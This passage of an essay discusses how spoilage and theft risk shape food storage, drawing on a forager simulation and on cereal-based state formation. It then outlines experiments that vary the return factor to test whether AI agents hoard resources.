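Spoilage affects how long a group can go without gathering more food. In *Does Low Spoilage Under Cold Conditions Foster Cultural Complexity*, Lee (2024) trained 1,000 reinforcement learners, each representing a group of foragers. Each day, a group can hunt, improve its skills or spend time on culture. The amount of food a hunt yields varies randomly between learners, as does the share of stored food that spoils each day, which ranges from 20% to 50%.

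At these rates, a larger catch doesn't last much longer. Suppose a group brings home enough food for 100 days. If 20% of what remains spoils each day, the food lasts 14 days, and twice as much food lasts only 17. If half spoils each day, 100 days' food lasts six days and 200 days' food lasts seven. A group whose food spoils this quickly therefore has to keep hunting, however large each catch is.

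Lee's results fit this pattern. In the model, each day of culture adds one point to a group's cultural score. Raising daily spoilage from 20% to 30% lowers the score by about 113 points on average, while an extra 1,000 units of food per hunt raises it by only 37. But Lee's linear fit predicts a score of about −146 for a group with an average yield and 50% spoilage, which the model's rules don't allow. Some groups also starve partway through the year, so a low score may reflect an early death as well as more time spent hunting.

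Lee varies R for artificial agents independently of the yield, which few others have done. But the paper reports how much culture the groups produce, not how much food they store. It also covers only stores that spoil very fast. At a loss of 20% a day, less than a quarter is left after a week.

Lee's model leaves out the risk that human stores will be stolen. Food that keeps well is also worth stealing, and Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali argue in *The Origin of the State* (2022) that this helps explain why some societies developed powerful rulers. Farmers harvest cereals at a predictable time and have to store them for months, so a tax collector or bandit knows when to come and what to take. Farmers can leave roots such as cassava in the ground until they need them. Cassava rots within days of being dug up, so it is less worth seizing.

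Mayshar, Moav and Pascali tested this with data on hundreds of pre-industrial societies. They found more levels of political hierarchy where the land could produce many more calories from cereals than from roots and tubers. Overall land productivity explained little once they accounted for this difference. Because they used data on what the land could grow rather than what people chose to plant, it is less likely that rulers caused the pattern by making farmers grow grain. But cereals also differ from roots and tubers in harvest time and ease of transport, so the study can't isolate the effect of storage.

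If this account is right, the resource that keeps best isn't always the best store for its owner. Suppose grain loses 5% a year to rot and a ruler takes a quarter of the rest, so the farmer's return factor is 0.71. If roots left in the ground lose 20% a year and nobody takes any, their return factor is 0.8. A weaker agent may therefore do better with resources that nobody else wants to take, while an agent strong enough to take what others have stored, like the ruler, has more reason to do so when the stores will last.

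### An experiment that varies only the return

Studies broadly find that people and jays store differently when the return changes, and that people and marsh tits store more when their supplies are uncertain. For artificial agents, no published study appears to have tracked a store over many periods while changing only the return, R. Nor does anyone appear to have tested whether agents with different goals become more alike when a resource compounds, although that question matters more for instrumental convergence.

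The first test could use a simple game in which an agent has 10 units left from the previous round and earns 1 unit per round. It scores the logarithm of what it consumes, and the game has a 4% chance of ending after each round, so β is 0.96. In one version the agent's income is safe, and in another it has a 5% chance per round of losing it permanently. In a third version, the game has a fixed deadline and the score depends only on the final stock. The table shows what a perfect player would do with its 10 units.

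| Return factor | Safe income | Income at risk | Only the final stock counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 0.90 | run the store down | run it down to about 4 | save everything |
| R = 0.95 | run the store down | run it down to about 6 | save everything |
| R = 1.00 | run the store down | build it up to about 14 | save everything |
| R = 1.03 | run the store down | build it up to about 49 | save everything |
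| R = 1.06 | build it up | build it up without limit | save everything |

The row for R = 1.03 is especially useful because stored units compound there but βR is still below 1. An agent that builds up a store in that row on a safe income may be following a general rule that saving is good. An agent that builds up a store in every row of the first column either values the store itself or hasn't understood the game.

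Words like "savings" and "spoilage" might prompt a language model to repeat familiar advice, so the experimenters should instead state how many units will be left next round. They could also call the units grain in some games and fuel in others. Before the game starts, they should check that the model can work out its next stock. *EconEvals* (2025) includes a similar check, in which models must make choices that fit a stated interest rate between 1% and 20%. For reinforcement learners, the experimenters could train one agent on several values of R and test it on others. They should record how much each agent gathers as well as how much it holds.

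The second test could give agents the goals of the farmers who wanted sheep, beehives or timber after ten periods, and vary only the growth rate of seed. If seed grows by less than about 11% a period, each agent should from the start hold the good it wants. If seed grows faster, all of them should hold seed until the last period.
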